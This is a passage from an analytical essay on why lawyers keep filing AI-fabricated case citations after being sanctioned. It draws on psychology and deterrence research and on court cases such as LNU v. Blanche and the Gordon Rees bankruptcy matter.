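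Researchers have since found similar changes in other settings. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot report that people who repeatedly use a biased AI system become more biased themselves, in several kinds of task and with a widely used image generator. Vicente and Matute mention a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues thought the clinicians had intuitively worked out what the model based its predictions on.

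### Warning people first

If people absorbed an AI's errors only because they didn't know it made them, a warning should prevent this. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this with the same tissue samples in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*.

In the first experiment, some students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. While the AI was on, the first group misclassified 13% of the samples where it erred and the second 20%, compared with 29% for a third group given neither figure. The two figures are equivalent, but the one about errors seems to have made people more careful. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased reduced these errors from about 30% to about 17%.

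The third experiment gave 243 people the same general warning, which hardly worked while the AI was on. The table shows the share of samples people got wrong, counting only the kind for which the AI's advice was always wrong.

| Study and group | First phase | Second phase, AI off for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment, with AI | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, second experiment, never with AI | 6% | 5% |
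| 2026, third experiment, with AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, third experiment, with AI, warned | 32% | 15% |
| 2026, third experiment, never with AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people after the AI was switched off. Their reason is that the warned group's 15% did not differ significantly from the 6% in the group that never had the AI, while the unwarned group's 24% did. But the 15% and the 24% did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that the warning had any effect. It does provide good evidence that people can know about an AI's errors and still follow them. About 85% of the warned group said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated the error rate at 20%, when it was 17%.

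A general warning doesn't tell people which recommendation is wrong. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a more specific warning in a study of deepfakes, realistic videos made with AI. They showed people a fake video of someone apparently confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and warned some of them beforehand that this particular video was fake. The video still influenced how guilty viewers thought the person was, even among those who believed the warning. This is probably the closest recent parallel to the warehouse fire, since these viewers knew exactly what was false and still reasoned from it.

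However, the effect doesn't appear every time someone retracts an accusation. The recent paper *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which people read 27 statements about a man called John, including an unpleasant claim that the researchers later retracted for some readers. There was mixed evidence that the retracted claim still affected those readers' impression of John. A vivid confession on video may be harder to set aside than one line in a list, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

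### Correcting a claim and correcting a method

All of this research concerns people who keep using a particular piece of information or rule after they have reason not to. The clearest match in the court cases is Mary Scott, who cited *Kenty* again after Judge Rice had singled it out. She may have been reasoning from a claim she knew to be false, as the warehouse students did. Or she may just have copied a paragraph from her earlier brief, in which case no theory of memory is needed to explain the repeated citation.

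In most of the other repeat cases, the errors themselves were new. Feldman had not cited the non-existent *Himmelstein v. Comcast* before, and Rajan's false citations in 2026 were in a motion about a different issue. Nobody had corrected these citations before, so the continued influence of corrected information cannot explain why the lawyers filed them. The lawyers had again taken citations from a tool and filed them without reading the cases.

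Correcting a false claim doesn't change the way it was produced. Suppose a lawyer puts 20 AI-written citations in every brief, on average one is false, and the lawyer never forgets a correction. The lawyer will never reuse the false citation from the first brief. But the second brief will still contain one false citation on average, because the lawyer produced its 20 new citations in the same way. The lawyer would be no safer to rely on, even without any continued influence effect.

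A method may rest on beliefs that also outlast a correction. A lawyer who learns that one case is invented may treat it as a freak result and go on believing that the tool finds cases. The mental-model explanation could account for this. The chatbot has a role in how the lawyer gets a brief written, and a notice that takes away that role without replacing it leaves a gap, as the empty closet did. This seems plausible for a lawyer after a first notice, but it's an analogy, and none of these experiments tested such beliefs. It also doesn't fit Rajan, who changed his mind about chatbots and still didn't open the cases.

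Vicente and Matute's findings apply better to some other jobs than to law. Their participants learned a way of classifying samples that they could apply to new cases because the AI always erred in the same direction. Hallucinated citations have no such pattern to learn, and lawyers who stop using AI don't start inventing cases themselves. But a radiologist who has worked for a year with software that tends to miss one kind of tumour may go on missing it after the hospital switches the software off. Telling the radiologist about one missed tumour might break the pattern, or they might treat it as a single mistake. Vicente and Matute could test this by showing participants the samples the AI got wrong before switching it off, then measuring how much of the 33% remained.

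## Why does skipping the check survive a fine?

To stop filing false citations, a lawyer has to open every case that the AI system cites, which can take hours. Skipping this check usually does the lawyer no visible harm, because many briefs contain no false citations, and judges and opponents miss some of the false citations in the rest. A fine raises the expected cost of skipping the check, but often by less than the value of the hours saved.

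### The price of a check

In money terms alone, skipping pays when

cost of checking > chance of an error × chance of getting caught × penalty.

Suppose a lawyer values an hour at $250 and needs three hours to read the cases in a brief, so the check costs $750. One unchecked brief in five contains a false citation, the court or the opponent catches one bad brief in four, and the fine is $3,000. (These numbers are invented, though the court in *Coomer v. Lindell* did fine the lawyers $3,000 each.) The expected fine is 0.2 × 0.25 × $3,000 = $150, so the lawyer saves $750 by skipping the check and loses an average of $150 in fines. The fine would have to be $15,000 for the expected fine to equal the cost of the check.

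Real fines are usually much lower. Rodriguez reviewed federal Rule 11 cases about AI-invented law and found fines of $250 to $7,500 on individual lawyers. At the top of that range, the expected fine in the example is $375, half the price of the check. The $15,500 sanction in *Couvrette* would raise the expected fine to $775, slightly more than the price of the check.

Getting caught doesn't always lead to a fine, either. In *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe*, a federal judge in California found three nonexistent citations in a motion and only warned the lawyer about future filings. Langham's count of monetary sanctions suggests this leniency is common, although most entries involve people without a lawyer. If only half the lawyers caught in the example had to pay, the expected fine would drop to $75.

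Orders to pay the other side's legal fees can make skipping the check cost more than doing it. Rodriguez lists eight such orders with a definite amount, from $1,485 to the $85,567.75 that Paul had to pay, and three exceed $15,000. If every lawyer caught faced a bill like Paul's, skipping would cost an average of about $4,280 per brief, more than five times the price of the check. But courts have made such awards in only a limited number of cases.

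Lawyers who get caught can also lose clients, their reputation or their licence. In the example, checking is cheaper if these losses exceed $12,000 on top of the fine, and losing one good client could easily cost that much. Once these losses are included, checking may well be cheaper for a lawyer with an established practice, but it may not be for one with few clients and little reputation to lose.

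Some of the harm falls on other people, so it may not affect the lawyer's choice. Feldman's client lost the lawsuit. Rodriguez points out that the lawyers in *Mata* had a real argument, because their appeals court had not settled whether a bankruptcy can pause the two-year time limit in the treaty on international flights. By relying on invented cases, they gave up the chance to argue this credibly. In a Puerto Rican case about a soccer league, where the judge identified at least 55 defective citations, the opponents' lawyers spent more than 250 hours on the filings. The opponents pay for those hours unless a court orders the other side to.

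The check may also be getting harder. Liu and colleagues found that early ChatGPT models mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations. For one of the GPT-4o models, the median was 105. A lawyer is less likely to recognise an obscure case and will need longer to work out what it decided.

Checking makes more financial sense after a first fine. Suppose the judge now catches four in five of the lawyer's bad briefs and the next fine is $5,000, as Rajan's was. The expected fine is then 0.2 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $800, slightly more than the check costs, even before counting any threat to the lawyer's licence. Someone who cared only about money would therefore become more careful after a fine, so the formula explains first errors better than repeat errors.

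This explanation fits Rajan better if we use the odds he may have believed instead of the true odds. He had a second AI tool check his citations. If he thought this left a 1% chance of an error, the expected fine was only $40, and three hours of reading would have looked like a waste. There is no sign in the record that he or any other lawyer worked this out, but people can respond to incentives without calculating them.

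### What ten quiet filings teach

Suppose a lawyer reads every case for a few months after a fine, then skips the check one busy night and isn't caught. If each unchecked filing still has the original 5% chance of getting the lawyer caught, the chance that ten in a row pass without consequence is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

On average, between one and two of those ten quiet filings contain a false citation that nobody noticed. The lawyer can't tell them from the others, and each one saved three hours. If the judge stays alert and catches four bad briefs in five, the chance of ten quiet filings drops to about 17%. So how long the judge stays alert may matter as much as the size of the fine.

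People who learn about a risk this way tend to treat it differently from people who read about it. The classic demonstration is a 2004 paper by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They gave 100 students at the Technion, a university in Israel, a set of choices between gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The others saw two buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one to play for real.

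In one choice, which resembles the lawyer's, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, a gamble that loses slightly more on average. Among students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned the odds by clicking.

The clicking students saw too few outcomes. They typically clicked about 15 times per problem, divided between two buttons, and across all the problems 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. When the rare outcome was bad, students who had seen it less often than its odds implied chose the risky option 92% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had seen it at least as often as its odds implied. The worst possible loss was only 64 cents, at two cents a point, and only 25 students in each group faced any given problem.

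Psychologists disagree about how to interpret this. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that the students hadn't given the rare event too little weight, because many of them had seen it less often than its true probability would predict. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, answer that this sampling error isn't the whole explanation. Both sides would expect a lawyer who has never been in trouble to feel safe, so the dispute matters mainly for a lawyer who has already paid a fine and has seen the rare event at first hand. If people go wrong only because they haven't seen the bad outcome, a fine should largely stop them from repeating the mistake.

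There is evidence that knowing the odds doesn't fully solve the problem. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* describes an experiment in which people knew the odds from the start. In each of 25 rounds, they chose between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, the same 5% risk as in the lawyer's example. At first, 51% of choices were for the certain loss. Once people could see how each round turned out, they soon came to prefer the gamble, choosing it 65% of the time. Both options had the same average loss, so choosing the gamble wasn't a mistake. But people were less cautious after seeing the outcomes than when they only knew the odds.

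A simple explanation is that people judge risk by a few past occasions. Suppose each unchecked brief has a 5% chance of causing trouble. A lawyer who goes by the last 13 will more often than not recall no trouble, since the chance that all 13 were fine is about 51% (0.95¹³).

A bad outcome also doesn't seem to have its strongest effect straight away. In 100-round experiments that Erev reviews, people were most likely to avoid a risky button 11 to 16 rounds after it had produced a rare loss, and least likely about three rounds after. Erev attributes this to people looking for similar moments in the past and, because losses are rare, finding only a few that followed one. I would not rely much on this to explain why several lawyers erred again within three weeks, because a round takes seconds and no judge explains to the player what went wrong.

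### Looking for something that is almost never there

A fined lawyer who resumes reading the cases may still miss errors if they are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people who search images for a target miss it far more often when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also prone to this, and that drivers are less likely to notice hazards that have become rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one image in ten contains one.

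If the same thing happens with citations, better AI tools will help less than their error rates suggest. Suppose 5% of a tool's citations are false and a lawyer who reads the cases misses one false citation in ten. Then 0.5% of all citations are false and get through. Now the tool improves until only 1% are false, but the lawyer finds so few that their attention slips and they miss four in ten. The share that gets through is 0.4%. The tool has become five times better, but the briefs have barely improved. (The numbers are again invented, and nobody seems to have measured this in lawyers.)

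Some of these misses come from haste, since people can catch their mistakes when they get a chance to correct their last answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed the misses mainly to mind wandering. A fine gives a lawyer a reason to concentrate, but it may not keep their mind from wandering while they check a long run of accurate citations.

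Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the effect, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one improved detection. It added short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also led people to report more targets that weren't there.

A citation check is more like this kind of search when the case is real and the lawyer has to notice, somewhere in 20 pages, that it doesn't support the argument. If the case doesn't exist, a lawyer who types the citation into a database will hardly overlook the result. Rare targets also can't explain the errors of Hewitt or Paul, because they didn't look.

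### When finding an error makes more work

A lawyer who finds a false citation has to replace it and may have to rewrite the argument that depended on it, which is a reason not to look too hard. If this extra work takes four hours at $250 an hour, and one brief in five needs it, the average cost of checking rises from $750 to $950, and the break-even fine rises from $15,000 to $19,000.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this kind of extra work makes people accept more errors. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States online and asked them to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures from the tables, but the researchers had prepared them and knew which ones were wrong. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the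 right one.

The extra work of supplying the right figure made people less willing to reject the AI's suggestions, so they let more wrong ones through. This result is prominent in the paper's summary, but the effect was weak. The same people also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and time spent, accuracy was the same in both groups.

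Wrongly accepting an AI's suggestion may do more harm than wrongly rejecting one. A lawyer who suspects a real case is invented loses a few minutes, while one who accepts an invented case may lose the client's lawsuit. A small shift towards accepting suggestions could therefore do harm even if the total number of mistakes stays the same.

The researchers also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, which made no meaningful difference. For some participants, the AI's first three figures were all wrong, and for others they were all right, but both groups checked the next seven about equally well. Nobody had pointed out the early errors, so this result doesn't show whether being told about them would have changed how people checked.

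How hard an error was to recognise did matter. People caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that were wrong under the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. A larger bonus would probably not have helped someone who didn't understand the rules. People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

Typing in a number takes seconds, and the participants earned about £2 for the whole task. If such a small burden has any effect, rewriting half a brief late at night might have a much larger one. But a lawyer also has far more to lose by letting an error through, and the experiment can't show whether the extra work or the higher stakes would matter more.

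### Certainty, severity and speed

Deterrence theory assumes that people weigh the costs and benefits of breaking a rule. In Rodriguez's account, a punishment deters through its certainty, its severity and how soon it follows the offence. The cost formula contains certainty (the chance of getting caught and penalised) and severity (the size of the penalty).

NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation*, a review of research on punishment, finds the evidence that punishment deters individual crime largely inconclusive. Most studies find that harsher punishment doesn't reduce crime, and some find that it increases crime. The review states with more confidence that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity.

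To measure how speeding tickets change behavior, researchers compared drivers on either side of the speeds that trigger a ticket or a higher fine. After a ticket, drivers' rate of speeding fell by a third, and their chance of getting another ticket fell by 70%. Fines more than twice as high had only a limited additional effect. Earlier tickets didn't make later ones more expensive, so the drivers were responding to the experience of punishment rather than to the prospect of a higher fine.

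This is good evidence for specific deterrence and against any claim that people never learn from a fine. However, a driver can read the speedometer at any moment and slow down with almost no effort, while a lawyer has no similar gauge and has to spend the three hours checking again for every brief.

Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021) compared the certainty and severity of punishment in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*. In four studies with 816 participants, they repeatedly tempted people to break a rule. Some faced frequent inspections with low fines, and others faced rare inspections with high fines, but the expected penalty was the same. Frequent inspections with low fines worked better, and the advantage was greatest among the people most inclined to break the rule.

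Governments often choose severe penalties anyway. The American Technion Society's *High-Tech Future* gives the example of Israel's heavy fine for not wearing a mask. *Big Data without Big Brothers* (Erev, Hreib and Teodorescu, 2024) argues that technology could make detection cheap enough for gentle penalties to replace many severe ones.

Even certain detection doesn't make checking worthwhile financially if the fine is too small, though. In the invented example, if judges caught every bad brief, a $3,000 fine would cost the lawyer an average of $600 per unchecked brief, still less than the $750 check. The fine would have to be at least $3,750. Teodorescu and colleagues compared policies with equal expected penalties, so their result doesn't mean that any small fine will work if inspections are frequent enough.

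In a survey of academics who study crime, 48% thought swift punishment plays a major role in deterrence and 24% thought it plays a minor one. But 35% knew of no evidence on the question, and another 22% described the evidence as scarce. Speed matters in the court cases for a more basic reason. A penalty can't deter errors that come before it, and Feldman's and Paul's errors came before theirs.

### Would Rodriguez's amendments help?

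Rodriguez proposes changing Rule 11 to make penalties more certain, quicker and heavier. The change most relevant to certainty is to what a judge must find before penalizing a lawyer. Most federal appeals courts ask whether the lawyer acted reasonably, but the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith when a judge raises the matter without a request from the other side.

In *United States v. Cohen*, the lawyer David Schwartz filed a motion citing three invented cases that had come from his client, Michael Cohen. Schwartz believed that another lawyer, whose work he respected, had found them. The judge saw "extreme carelessness" at most, and could not sanction Schwartz without a finding of bad faith. Skipping a check is usually carelessness, so a rule that punishes only bad faith will miss many of the people it most needs to reach. Rodriguez wants judges everywhere to apply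 the reasonableness test instead.

The second proposal would remove the 21-day grace period for invented law, so that opponents could report it to the court at once. But the grace period rewards lawyers who withdraw a bad filing quickly. Without it, a lawyer who gets a warning like MacMull's email to Feldman would have less to gain by admitting the problem, a drawback Rodriguez doesn't discuss at length.

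The third proposal would let judges order lawyers to pay the other side's costs without a separate motion for sanctions. This is probably the strongest one. None of the fines would exceed the break-even point in the example, but three of the eight fee awards that Rodriguez lists would. That is still a minority, and fee awards remain uncommon. Possible fee awards also give opponents a reason to look for false citations, which raises the chance of detection.

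Rodriguez also wants official guidance that lawyers must confirm that each authority exists and supports their point, and can't leave this to another person or a machine. Such guidance would have settled Rajan's argument about whether the judge's order required "human verification only".

The case for all these changes rests partly on Rodriguez's inference that the present penalties have failed to deter lawyers, because the number of cases is rising. But growing use of AI can raise that number even if penalties make lawyers more careful, and the same article cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private US firms already used generative AI at work. The rise shows that penalties haven't been enough to stop the problem, but it doesn't show that heavier ones would work better.

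The appeals courts' disagreement over whether judges can punish carelessness could provide a better test. If the certainty of punishment matters, briefs written with AI should contain fewer false citations in regions where judges can punish it. A researcher would have to check a random sample of briefs from each region, because judges who can impose sanctions more easily may also look harder for false citations and write more decisions about them.

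### What heavier penalties could do

Judges who want heavier penalties have a reasonable case, even if rising numbers don't prove it. The fines in Rodriguez's survey are small compared with the time a lawyer saves by skipping the check in brief after brief, and with the possible harm. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, Judge Wilner found a brief's authorities persuasive enough to look them up, and discovered that they didn't exist. He wrote that he had almost included them in a court order.

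Heavy penalties may also work best on people who have only read about them. Erev cites a study by Kahneman and Tversky in which 80% of people preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Most lawyers know about sanctions only from the news, so a report of an $85,000 fee award may frighten them more than the odds justify. This supports the Connecticut judge's view that an "eye-catching sanction" might be necessary.

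The fear will probably fade in lawyers who use AI every week without trouble, as the caution did in Erev's experiment. It may also mislead policymakers about what works, because they too read about penalties more often than they experience them.

Critics of the mandatory sanctions of 1983 to 1993 complained that the sanctions discouraged lawyers from making new legal arguments and led to side disputes over the sanctions. The first complaint has little force here, because lawyers can make honest new arguments without citing invented cases. The second still applies, because larger fee awards give both sides more to fight about.

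For lawyers who have already been fined, the size of the next fine may matter less than whether anyone is still checking their work. Judge Scott doubled Rajan's fine from $2,500 to $5,000, but the speeding research suggests that the doubling alone may add little deterrence. She also warned that a third misuse will lead to a disciplinary referral, which is a much greater threat, but only if someone looks up the cases in his next brief.

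## Why do apologies and new policies leave the cause in place?

A lawyer who wants to avoid a second fine has to work out what caused the first error, but also has to explain the error to a judge, and often to a client and an employer. The explanation that least damages the lawyer's reputation may misidentify the cause, and a fix based on it can fail even if it is sincere and expensive.

### Do people stop listening when they fail?

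*Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) tested whether people learn as much from being wrong as from being right. In five studies, 1,674 participants answered questions that had two possible answers, and the researchers then told them they were right or wrong. Either message reveals the correct answer, because someone who learns that A is wrong knows it must be B. Eskreis-Winkler's *Oops!* describes a version in which more than 300 telemarketers answered ten questions about customer service.

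On a later test, people had learned less from hearing that they were wrong than from hearing that they were right, even when the researchers rewarded learning and even when learning from failure took less mental effort. People also remembered fewer of their own answers after failing. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure threatens their self-image. Consistent with this, people learned just as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes.

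*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, a published critique, offers a more mundane explanation for results on the main task, in which people learn the meaning of symbols. People who learn nothing from feedback may repeat their first answer, which the scoring counts as correct only if they were right the first time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of people in each group learn the answer and 70% of the rest repeat what they said before. The group that was right at first scores 40% + 42% = 82%, and the group that was wrong scores 40% + 18% = 58%, although both groups learned equally well. The critique also includes an experiment that produced the same pattern without feedback. In their *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures”*, the original researchers accept that consistency matters in some versions of the task but deny that it explains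 their own results.

Other researchers have replicated the effect. *Failure to Learn From Failure Is Mitigated* (Keith, Horvath and colleagues, 2021) reports it in two experiments with 520 people, and *Learning from failure* (2024) reports it in three more. But a replication that keeps the original scoring can't resolve the critique. People do seem to score worse after failure on these tasks, but it's still unclear why.

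Keith and colleagues also found that the effect shrank when the payment was framed as a loss, and when the feedback included corrective information. Lawyers who file false citations usually get both, since they stand to lose money and the judge explains what was wrong. This suggests they should learn better than the telemarketers did. But a public order from a judge is presumably a much bigger threat to self-image than a quiz. Fishbach's later review, *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, concludes that failure teaches less than success but more than passive experience, which is less pessimistic than the title of the 2019 paper.

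*Learning from My Success and from Others’ Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) examines 71 heart surgeons who performed more than 6,500 operations over ten years using a technique that was new at the time. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from their colleagues’ failures than from their colleagues’ successes.

KC and colleagues drew on attribution theory, which concerns how people explain outcomes. People tend to credit their successes to themselves and blame their failures on circumstances, but they more readily put someone else's failure down to what that person did. Surgeons may sometimes be right to blame circumstances, because an operation can go badly however well they perform it. A lawyer who cites an invented case has less of an excuse. (Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 over data in other papers, and the surgery study was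 not one of them.)

People can also avoid bad news. *You Think Failure Is Hard?*, a review by Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, mentions the "ostrich effect", in which investors stop checking their finances when the stock market drops. A lawyer who has just learned that one brief contains invented cases has a similar reason not to reread earlier briefs.

### What lawyers blame

In September 2025, reporters at 404 Media used Charlotin's database to find US cases in which lawyers had formally explained their AI-caused errors, then pulled the court records. The resulting article, *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, collects the causes the lawyers named, and they most often blamed their assistants.

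An Indiana lawyer said the court had given him only three days to file, so he had a paralegal draft the brief. A New York lawyer described dizziness, vertigo and confusion, then reported finding malware and signs of remote access on his office computer. He was "shocked" that the filed document cited different cases from the ones he remembered. Lawyers in Michigan blamed an internet outage shortly before a midnight deadline. A Washington lawyer who had ignored a warning from Lexis to double-check citations thought editing software might have added the false quotations.

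A Texas lawyer blamed email trouble, his own frustration, and a law clerk filling in for his absent assistant. He enclosed a $480 invoice from a computer company for repairing the printer and changing the screen's background and brightness.

These lawyers were writing to judges who could punish them, so they gave explanations they thought a judge might accept, which may not be the ones they believed. 404 Media also looked for cases with formal explanations, so its sample may underrepresent lawyers who simply said "I didn't check." Some of the excuses are surely true, including one from a lawyer whose spouse had recently died.

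Many of the accounts also mention, almost in passing, that the lawyer did not check the citations. The bereaved lawyer had reviewed a clerk's draft without checking its citations. A Florida lawyer who blamed a hired paralegal admitted that he "did not review the authority cited", and the Texas lawyer had read his clerk's draft without examining the cases properly.

One way to find the cause worth fixing is to imagine the same office without the named cause. If the Texas lawyer's email works and his assistant is back at her desk, another clerk can still hand him a draft with invented cases in it. If the Indiana lawyer has three weeks instead of three days, he may still file the paralegal's draft unread, as Paul did when he filed almost two weeks early. If either lawyer opens every cited case, he will find the false citations and remove them, regardless of who or what added them.

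The Texas lawyer banned his staff from using AI, which works only if they obey or he finds out when they don't. He also required anyone who helps with a draft to give him a printout of each cited case with the relevant passage marked. Nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, and if he reads the marked passage, he can see whether a real case supports the argument.

In Louisiana, a lawyer blamed an AI-assisted version of Westlaw and promised to cross-check citations by hand in databases without AI. That should catch invented cases, but it will catch a real case cited for the wrong point only if the lawyer also reads the decision.

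Blaming an assistant doesn't necessarily protect the lawyer either. In April 2026, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang fined California lawyer Lenden Webb, mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed AI-fabricated citations. Penalties for failing to supervise appear to be rare, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026).

### The firm that had already banned AI

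Mike Sethi and William Rounds work at a California immigration firm that, by their account, prohibited AI. The firm employed unlicensed law graduates to write the legal arguments in its briefs and told them to check their own citations. Sethi and Rounds told the court in *LNU v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) that they did "not normally vet" those citations themselves.

Sethi signed an asylum brief that cited two nonexistent decisions, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed invented or misplaced quotations to two real ones. The government's lawyers did not point out any of this in their answering brief. While preparing for oral argument, Rounds himself discovered that the two decisions didn't exist.

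Sethi then asked the court to correct what he called "typographical errors". He replaced "Eduardo" with *Udo v. Garland* and "Lay" with *Lai v. Holder*, two real cases with similar names but different volume and page numbers. Neither real case supported the main point for which he had cited the invented one, and he didn't mention the quotations.

At the argument, Rounds suggested a copy-and-paste error and told the judges three times that nobody had used AI. A few minutes later he conceded that AI use was "possible". When the judges ordered both lawyers to show cause, they identified two other appeals in which Sethi's briefs cited non-existent cases, including "Eduardo" again. Sethi and Rounds now accepted that AI was probably the source. They said they hadn't suspected AI because the firm had banned it.

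The judges did not believe them, since a typo could not plausibly turn *Udo* into "Eduardo" with a different volume and page. If the lawyers were telling the truth, though, the ban had done harm, because it hadn't stopped the graduates from using AI and had given the people signing the briefs a reason to look for another explanation.

Blaming a typing error also led to the wrong repair. Sethi and Rounds searched for real cases that resembled the invented ones, as they would to fix a mistyped citation, when they needed to ask whether the argument had any support at all. After the show-cause order, Sethi filed a correction in one of the other appeals. It again replaced the invented cases with real ones and called the invented ones simply "errors".

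The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It said it might have imposed lighter sanctions if they had disclosed the AI use in the first correction and apologised for not checking the brief. It also required everyone at the firm, for two years, to state under penalty of perjury whether AI was used in a filing.

The firm hired a licensed lawyer to read its brief writers' drafts. This addresses the cause much more directly than the ban did, but the Ninth Circuit also requires whoever signs a brief to personally read the cases it cites.

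### Do penalties teach people to hide errors?

The Ninth Circuit wrote that "there is no upside to denying the use of generative AI". That was true for Sethi and Rounds, whose denials had failed, but it is less obvious for a lawyer who has found an invented case in an old brief and is deciding whether to tell anyone.

In money terms alone, hiding the error pays when

chance of discovery × cost of a failed cover-up > cost of admitting the error

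is false. Suppose that admitting an error costs a lawyer $2,000 and a failed cover-up costs $10,000. Hiding it is then cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below one in five. If courts add $6,000 to the fine for the error itself, the two costs become $8,000 and $16,000, and hiding is cheaper up to a chance of one in two. Heavier fines can therefore encourage concealment even if they also make lawyers more careful in the first place. (These numbers are invented too.) If courts multiplied both costs by four instead, the threshold would stay at one in five.

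The critics of heavy penalties have a point. The usual reply is that courts treat candid lawyers more gently, and Adam Feldman's review of 100 resolved US cases supports it. Feldman took recent matters involving lawyers from Charlotin's database and kept only those in which AI played a meaningful part and the record showed how the lawyer responded after the error was discovered. Nearly every case with a very serious original error ended in serious consequences. Serious consequences were also markedly less common for lawyers who promptly admitted the error, and substantially more common for those who gave misleading explanations or shifted the blame.

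This is a correlation, and lawyers who quickly admit errors may also have made smaller ones or have better records. A larger problem is that the database omits successful cover-ups. Feldman could compare lawyers who admitted their errors only with lawyers whose excuses failed, but a lawyer with an invented case in an old brief is also weighing the chance that nobody will ever check it.

The Ninth Circuit case shows why that chance matters. The government had missed the false citations, and Sethi's misleading correction prompted the judges' questions at the argument. The judges also found false quotations that the correction had left out, so silence might not have saved him, though a cynical lawyer could still conclude that he should have kept quiet.

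Some judges have been lenient. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* reports that Judge Michael Simon in Oregon imposed no formal sanctions after a lawyer accepted responsibility and the firm pledged to educate its staff. Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026) describes a California employment case in which the judge declined to penalise a lawyer for an allegedly invented citation because she had promptly corrected the brief and said her firm had acted to prevent another. He did penalise her and her client for cancelling a deposition at the last minute.

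Leniency gives lawyers a reason to disclose errors, and without disclosure neither the court nor the lawyer's colleagues can do much about them. But judges have to decide based mostly on apologies, corrections and new policies, which don't show whether the lawyer will read the cases cited in the next brief. Candour is good evidence that a lawyer accepts the correction, but much weaker evidence that they have changed how they work. Mary Scott and Hewitt, for example, apologised to a judge in writing and filed more false citations within a week.

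### Gordon Rees and the policy it already had

Gordon Rees is one of the 100 highest-earning US law firms. In June 2023, six days after the *Mata* decision, it adopted a policy that prohibited lawyers from releasing AI-generated material before verifying its accuracy.

Two years later Cassie Preston, a lawyer in its Atlanta office, represented a creditor in the bankruptcy of an Alabama hospital. According to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 2025), Judge Christopher Hawkins told Preston at two hearings in July 2025 that the regulations she cited did not support her argument. On 29 July she filed a motion asking him to reconsider his rulings. It contained invented cases and quotations. The next day the firm, which knew nothing about this, issued an updated AI policy with more emphasis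 on verification.

Two opponents listed the false citations on 21 August. Five days later, less than 90 minutes before a hearing, Preston filed two more papers, which contained further errors and reused one of the invented quotations, this time attributing it to a different case. In one, she argued that "citation errors do not justify punishment". When Judge Hawkins asked whether anyone had used AI for the motion, Preston answered "No, sir" and said that a younger lawyer had started it. She later admitted that she had known someone else used AI, and that this person was not an associate at the firm.

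During the hearing, Judge Hawkins offered the firm's lawyer a break and encouraged her to speak to the firm's leaders. According to Gordon Rees's response to the court (2025), she did not speak to them, and management learned of the problem only from the judge's show-cause order two days later. The opponents had already explained the errors in detail by then, but the firm could not learn from their warning because its lawyer had not passed it on.

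The firm then paid the other parties' legal fees of $55,721.20 in full. A partner went through about 2,700 of Preston's documents to find the court filings with citations, checked them, and found one other affected case, in Georgia. The firm assigned a partner to every case Preston had been handling alone. In September it adopted a separate policy on checking citations, and in October it trained its partners, using the Alabama case as a warning.

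Judge Hawkins reprimanded Preston and revoked her permission to appear in his court. He concluded that the firm "has not acted in bad faith" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) and did not sanction it. ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* reports that he did order the firm to give its lawyers the opinion and the new policies and to verify that they had received both. The firm had found no record that Preston ever acknowledged either of its AI policies.

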